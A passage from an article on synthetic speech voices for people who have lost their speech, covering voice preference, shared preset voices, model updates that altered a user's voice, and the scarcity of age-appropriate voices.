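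The wrong voice could be physically unpleasant. One person described a "visceral" reaction to the breathy voice. Another said of the more popular blend, "It was my voice." Some liked voices that did not sound quite human, which a developer who judged only by naturalness might have removed.

People who share a synthetic voice can also be mistaken for one another. In *Making my voice and owning its future*, a man who uses a voice called "Graham" explains that many of his friends have the same one. In a meeting, someone else with that voice could get the credit for his idea. His example shows how low speaker diversity can affect daily life, although his problem comes from a shared preset rather than from a system that generates similar voices on request.

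People can also lose a voice that suits them when a company updates its model. Weinberg, who lost his speech at fifteen, used voices that sounded nothing like him for more than ten years before he created one with an Argentine accent in ElevenLabs. After the company updated its model, the voice began to change accent in the middle of sentences. An update could presumably also change a voice's apparent age or gender. Companies could prevent this by keeping old model versions available to people who depend on them.

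There is much less evidence about age. Tobii Dynavox, which makes communication devices, offers more than 350 ready-made voices in 100 languages, including some children's voices. An average of three or four voices per language is too few to give every language a choice of girls', boys' and older people's voices, so a child may have to speak with an adult's voice.

It is hard to say how much this matters to the child, or to an 80-year-old who sounds 40. People can get used to a voice. Colin Portnuff, an engineer who lost his speech to motor neuron disease, used a generic American man's voice and said in 2006 that he was beginning to identify with it. Weinberg's experience suggests that others do not adapt even after many years. Researchers could test this by giving device users a voice that matches their age for a few weeks and one that doesn't for a few more, in random order. They could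 record how often users speak, how others respond and which voice users choose to keep.
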